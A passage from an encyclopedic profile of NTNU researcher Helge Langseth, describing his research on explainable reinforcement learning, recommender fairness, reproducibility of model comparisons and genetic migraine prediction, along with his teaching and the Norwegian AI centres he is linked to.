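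Other researchers have since tested concept-based explanations on large language models. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used structural causal models to build a benchmark for these explanations. They found that proprietary models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because the developers had trained them to be.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

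In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act in an environment to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy, which determines the action in each situation, is usually a neural network. Langseth has worked on both how agents learn and how to explain them. He published two papers with Ludvig Killingberg in 2023, one on Bayesian methods for exploring an environment and one on distributional reinforcement learning, where the agent estimates the probability distribution of future reward, not just its average.

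Langseth worked on explanation with Yanzhe Bekkemoen, whose 2025 doctoral thesis at NTNU is subtitled "Simplifying Agent Behavior". In 2024 they published ASAP, a method that summarises an agent's policy by reducing its many possible situations to a smaller number of abstract ones. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* followed in *Machine Learning* in 2025.

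Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), by another group, describes a common procedure. The researchers first train a neural network, the "teacher", until it earns a high reward. They record what it does in many situations and fit a simpler "student", such as a small decision tree, to the recorded actions. They repeat the recording and fitting several times, because the student's mistakes may lead it into situations the teacher never reached.

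Even a small decision tree is hard to read if it tests single pixels. Using concepts instead solves this part of the problem, because a driver can check a rule such as "brake if the car ahead is close". But the system must still determine from the pixels whether the car is close, and if a neural network does this, that step remains opaque.

A readable student policy may earn less reward than the teacher it imitates, and how often the two agree is a poor guide to this loss. If a student chooses the teacher's action 99% of the time, independently at each step, it will deviate at least once in 63% of 100-step tasks. Some deviations are harmless and others end the task, so researchers have to run the student and measure its reward. The result shows only how it performs in the environments they tested, which are usually simulations.

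### Fair recommendations and unreliable comparisons

Bjørnar Vassøy led Langseth's research on fairness in recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, films or jobs. In 2024 the two published a survey of consumer-side fairness, which concerns how such systems treat their users rather than sellers. A system may suggest different jobs to men and women even if nobody has entered their gender, because it can infer gender from what they clicked on. *Opt-in Transparent Fairness for Recommender Systems*, which Vassøy wrote with Benjamin Kille and Langseth in 2025, is about letting users choose whether to receive fairer recommendations. People who want suggestions based on their full history can keep them, but this limits the effect on society. Suppose a system shows a well-paid job to 30% of men and 20% of women, and a fair version would show it to 25% of both. If 40% of each group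 opt in, 28% of men and 22% of women see the job, so more than half of the gap remains. An experiment on stored data can measure such gaps, but not how many people would opt in.

A 2023 study by Odd Erik Gundersen, Saeid Shamsaliei, Håkon Slåtten Kjærnli and Langseth examined how chance in training can reverse the conclusion of a comparison between neural networks. A network's starting values and the order of its training data can be random, for example, so the same program can give a different score each time. Suppose network A is correct 90% of the time on average and network B 89.5%, and each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If researchers train each network once, B scores higher about 24% of the time. If they train each ten times, B has the higher average only about 1% of the time. Repeated training is expensive for large networks, so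 researchers may be tempted to train each one only once. Even many runs show only which network is better on the test data.

### Predicting migraine from genes

Danelakis, Kumelj and colleagues (2025) studied people rather than benchmarks in *Diagnosing migraine from genome-wide genotype data*, published in the neurology journal *Brain*. Langseth was one of ten main authors. Twin studies suggest that about half of the variation in migraine risk is heritable, but the 123 genetic locations known from the largest earlier study explain only 11.2% of that half. Part of the gap may be due to interactions between genes, where one variant matters only when another is present. The standard method, a polygenic risk score, adds up the effects of separate variants and can't represent these interactions.

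The data came from the Trøndelag Health Study, a survey of adults in the Norwegian county where NTNU is located. Of the 43,197 participants in the analysis, 10,286 had migraine and 32,911 had no headaches. Danelakis and colleagues trained many kinds of models on 90% of the participants and tested the best ones on the rest. The earlier genetic study had included these participants, so the researchers first removed the participants' contribution from its results to make the test fair.

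They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with migraine above a randomly chosen person without headaches. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Genetic variants | Best machine learning model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | Gradient boosting | 0.63 |
| 7,771 | Gradient boosting | 0.63 |
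| 7,840 | Gradient boosting | 0.63 |
| 140,467 | Naive Bayes | 0.62 |

Polygenic scores reached AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59, and the difference was statistically significant for all four sets of variants. An AUC of 0.63 is still far too low for diagnosis. The task was also easier than a doctor's, because the comparison group excluded people with other kinds of headache. The diagnoses came from questionnaires, though a neurologist had validated the method in interviews.

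Danelakis and colleagues conclude that migraine may depend on interactions between genes, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees and can represent interactions. However, it may have outperformed the polygenic scores because it learned directly from this population, while the scores relied on effects estimated elsewhere. Naive Bayes can't represent interactions, but it performed best on the largest set. The researchers attribute this to having too few people for so many variants, which could hide any interactions.

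The biological results are more encouraging. The variants that most influenced the models pointed to many of the genes already linked to migraine, and to pathways related to botulinum toxin and the receptor for a molecule called CGRP. Doctors already treat migraine with botulinum toxin and with drugs that block CGRP. *Machine Diagnostics and Machine Phenotyping of Migraine* (2026) covers the same 43,197 people but adds general clinical information to the genetic data and also searches for subgroups of patients.

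## Teaching, NTNU's AI centres and public statements

Langseth teaches much of what he has researched, from the basics of Bayesian networks to variational inference. His NTNU staff page lists two courses, Artificial Intelligence Methods (TDT4171) for third-year students and Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence (DT8122) for doctoral students. *IDI's Artificial Intelligence(AI) Courses*, an undated NTNU overview, also lists him as the teacher of Machine Learning Introduction, one of the two courses that TDT4171 now builds on.

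### Artificial Intelligence Methods

According to NTNU's *Artificial Intelligence Methods*, the spring 2026 course covers three ways of reasoning. A rule-based program applies fixed rules, such as "if the pump is hot, check the oil". A case-based program looks for a similar pump that somebody has already repaired. A model-based program works out the answer from a description of how pumps behave, such as a Bayesian network. Most of the course covers model-based reasoning, especially with uncertain or missing information, and the main tools are Bayesian networks and decision graphs.

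A decision graph is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for choices and for their costs or benefits, so a program can use it to recommend an action. In the Bayesian network example above, suppose that replacing the component costs 10 and that leaving a faulty one in place causes a breakdown costing 100. If the unreliable alarm sounds, the chance of a fault is 16%, so leaving the component alone has an expected cost of 16. Replacing it is cheaper, even though the component is probably fine. If the alarm is silent, the chance of a fault is about 0.05%, so leaving the component alone is cheaper.

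The same graph gives the value of the alarm. An owner without one does best to leave every component in place, at an average cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1. An owner with an alarm replaces the 5.9% of components that set it off and misses a fault in 0.05% of cases:

0.059 × 10 + 0.0005 × 100 = 0.64

The alarm therefore saves 0.36 per component and is worth installing only if it costs less than that. Langseth and Jensen used the same reasoning in their troubleshooting work to decide when asking the user a question is worth the cost.

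The course ends with modern machine learning. Its two textbooks are Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Deep learning has evidently not displaced Bayesian networks and decision graphs, which were already the main frameworks in the spring 2016 version of NTNU's *Artificial Intelligence Methods*. That version also included an introduction to neural networks. The course's format has changed more. In 2016 the language was Norwegian and students handed in a portfolio, while in 2026 the whole grade depended on a four-hour exam in English. NTNU assigned exam rooms for 350 candidates.

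### The doctoral course and the ProbAI school

Doctoral students can take DT8122 only by attending the Probabilistic AI School (ProbAI), an annual summer school. They then receive a data analysis or machine learning task, and each submits a report and code, which the examiners pass or fail. NTNU's autumn 2024 course description, *DT8122*, divides the subject into two parts. The first covers probabilistic models, variational inference and probabilistic programming, in which the user writes a model as a short program and the software does the inference. The second covers deep generative models such as variational autoencoders. It also covers Bayesian neural networks, where each weight has a probability distribution, so the spread of the network's outputs reflects how uncertain the weights are.

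This is close to the content of the 2021 survey that Langseth co-wrote. The reading list includes Kingma and Welling's paper on autoencoders and the paper on Pyro, Uber's programming tool. Students also learn the mean-field method, a simplification that treats unknown quantities as independent. It can make a program understate the uncertainty in its results. If two quantities each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best mean-field approximation gives the correct averages but reduces each variance to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

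Langseth teaches variational inference at the school. ProbAI announced that he and Nielsen would teach a day on it in Vilnius in August 2026, and the programme for another ProbAI school lists Andrés Masegosa, a co-author from the AMIDST project, alongside them. Langseth has also had some part in running the school. NTNU's *ProbAI 2022* (2022) lists him as one of four contacts, with David Baumgartner, Eliezer de Souza da Silva and Tárik Salem, all of whom have written papers with him.

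The school began in Trondheim in 2019 and has since been held in Helsinki, Rio de Janeiro and Copenhagen, according to NTNU's *ProbAI*. In 2022 more than 750 people applied and 150 took part. In 2023 almost 700 applied and 160 people of 46 nationalities took part, as Baumgartner (2023) reports in *Record participants at AI Summer school*. He calls the 2023 school the largest so far, although the online one in 2021 had more than 200 students. Recordings from earlier years are on ProbAI's YouTube channel.

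### Doctoral students

Langseth was one of three supervisors of Anna Rodum Bjøru's thesis on causal explanations. He probably also supervised Yanzhe Bekkemoen's 2025 thesis on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, since NTNU's page *Yanzhe Bekkemoen* lists both men in the entry for it. NorwAI's *PhD Theses* includes Bekkemoen among candidates who worked on the centre's projects with outside funding.

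He probably also supervised Salem and Baumgartner, who were both doctoral researchers in 2022. Salem wrote with Langseth and Heri Ramampiaro, an NTNU colleague, about forecasting power grid imbalances within the hour and about prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. In 2023, Baumgartner, Langseth, Ramampiaro and others published a collection of test data for programs that detect anomalies in measurements over time. Joint papers are only indirect evidence of supervision, and Ramampiaro may have been their main supervisor.

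### The Norwegian Open AI Lab

NAIL began as the Telenor-NTNU AI-Lab, a joint laboratory of NTNU and the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. According to NTNU's *Professorship in AI and Machine Learning* (2017), a flyer for a new post, they established the lab in 2016, and it started work on 1 January 2017, hosted by the Department of Computer Science. The new professor was to have a leading role in the lab and work on methods for very large data sets. Two government ministers were due at the official opening on 8 March. The lab had 50 workstations, open to all NTNU students and academic staff, and SINTEF reported that one professor would manage it.

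It became the Norwegian Open AI Lab in August 2018. Øien (2018), then dean of the faculty that includes Langseth's department, dates the announcement to 14 August in *NTNUs strategiske satsing på kunstig intelligens (AI)*. SINTEF's *A strengthened national powerhouse for artificial intelligence in Norway* describes how Telenor, NTNU and SINTEF invited other Norwegian businesses to join. The bank DNB, the energy company Equinor, the technology group Kongsberg and the risk management company DNV became partners that year.

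By the end of 2020 the lab had 12 partners, a core team of 12 professors and more than 75 doctoral students, according to *Top 10 signs that Norway's Open AI Lab has lived up to expectations*, a favourable account by Telenor, a founder of the lab. Telenor also credits the lab with launching an introductory AI course for the Norwegian public in 2020 and contributing to the national AI strategy, but does not mention Langseth in connection with either.

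Ramampiaro was the lab's director in 2023, according to a photo caption in NTNU's *Artificial Intelligence*, and he is now head of the Department of Computer Science. NTNU's *People* lists Langseth among the 13 members of the core team, with no lab title beside his name. His former supervisor Aamodt and his co-author Gundersen belong to the larger research team.

### NorwAI and other projects

The Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation (NorwAI) is a separate centre with the same host department. It started in November 2020 with 260 million kroner from the Research Council of Norway and its industrial partners, and was planned to run for eight years. Telenor's *New Norwegian AI centre ready to shape the future* describes its purpose as developing methods for the efficient and responsible use of AI in industry. NTNU professor Jon Atle Gulla heads the centre.

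Four other institutions do research with NTNU in the centre: SINTEF, the Norwegian Computing Center and the universities of Oslo and Stavanger. NorwAI's *About* also lists companies that could supply data and practical problems, including banks, the grid operator Statnett, the broadcaster NRK and the media group Schibsted. Langseth is one of five NTNU researchers beside the centre's name in NTNU's *Research areas*, which also connects him with these projects:

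| Project | Subject | Others listed |
|---|---|---|
| EXAIGON | Explainable AI for gradual adoption by industry | Anastasios Lekkas |
| RICO | Robust intelligent control | Odd Erik Gundersen |
| EXPOSED | Fish farming in exposed waters | Kerstin Bach, Keith Downing |
| PRAI | Predicting how risers respond | None |
| DeepInMotion | Infant movements as early signs of disease | Heri Ramampiaro, Inga Strümke |
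| NorHEAD | Headache research | Heri Ramampiaro |
| MI-HEAD | Machine intelligence in headache research | None |

EXAIGON concerns AI systems that businesses depend on. Users need to understand these systems' output before they can rely on it. NTNU advertised two PhD positions on the project, with a deadline in February 2021, under the title *2 PhD research fellowship positions within "Explainable AI systems for business-critical applications"*.

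RICO ran from 2022 to 2025 with a budget of 14 million kroner and support from the Research Council. The partners were NTNU, SINTEF and three companies, including the power company TrønderEnergi. These details come from an academic CV on NTNU's servers, which seems to be Gundersen's and lists its owner as project leader. NTNU still lists RICO as an ongoing project, so other projects on that list may also have ended.

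Several of the projects match papers by Langseth. Currents can make risers, the pipes that connect a well on the seabed to a platform, vibrate and eventually wear out. In 2022 and 2024 he published studies of these vibrations with Martin Lieberkind Andersen and others. One used Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a model with few trial runs. His 2017 paper with Bjørn Magnus Mathisen and Aamodt on predicting whether marine operations will succeed is close to the subject of EXPOSED, and the migraine study is close to the subjects of the two headache projects. A person's name beside a project does not show how much of the work they did.

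### Lectures and public statements

No press interview or opinion piece by Langseth about AI has been found. NTNU's list of his outreach runs from 1998 to 2024 and consists almost entirely of presentations at research conferences. The only publication of his that NTNU labels as popular science is the 1998 paper with Lindqvist on systems that can be partly broken. The label is probably a mistake, since the same list also includes the paper as an academic article in the same journal.

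In 2013 he gave a talk called "Beating the bookie" at a Scandinavian AI conference, about statistical models for predicting football matches. Bookmakers build a margin into their odds, so a bettor using a model that predicts well can still lose money. At odds of 1.90, for example, a bettor must win more than 52.6% of the time to make a profit.

Langseth gave two lectures on broader subjects in 2015. One was "Research Frontiers in Recommender Systems", at the event AI and BigData in a Digital World. He had by then worked on recommendations for at least six years. He and Nielsen used latent variables to represent what people's tastes have in common, so that a program can predict a person's opinion of a film from other people's ratings. In 2015 they published a version for large data sets. He gave the other lecture, whose title translates roughly as "Big Data: An art to extract knowledge from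 large numbers?", at TEKMAR, a Norwegian aquaculture conference.

In March 2019 he was due to speak at BigInsight in Oslo on "Deep learning or probabilities". His research soon combined the two, and the first version of the survey on neural networks inside probabilistic models came out the same year.

Langseth has since written about AI for people in other fields. In 2024 he and four co-authors, including Anker Stubberud, published the review "Artificial intelligence and headache" in the medical journal *Cephalalgia*. In 2026 he and Stubberud published a Norwegian book chapter, "Bruk av kunstig intelligens i kvantitativ forskning" (Use of artificial intelligence in quantitative research). NTNU classes it as an academic chapter, so its intended readers are probably students and researchers rather than the general public.

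He was also one of 14 co-authors of a 2024 conference presentation whose title claims that machine learning can predict migraine "with high accuracy" from genes and other clinical data. The later study in *Brain* used genes alone, and its predictions were far from accurate enough for diagnosis, so the claim does not apply to it.

Langseth and Nielsen make a more general argument about AI in their teaching material. Masegosa (2025) used it in *Introduction to Probabilistic Machine Learning*, a set of slides for a summer school on the evaluation of AI, and credited them on the first slide. The slides contrast traditional machine learning, which gives a single prediction and ignores uncertainty, with probabilistic methods, which give a distribution. People also need to know how certain a prediction is, and one of the examples is the risk of a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who sees only "healthy"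 can't tell whether the program gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%, and at 51% the patient clearly needs more tests.

The argument is sound, but the contrast is overstated, since many ordinary classifiers also give probabilities. A probability is useful only if it is roughly right. Among patients classified as healthy with 90% confidence, for example, about 90% should actually be healthy. A probabilistic model with a false assumption can give probabilities that are far off, as naive Bayes did with the duplicated alarm.
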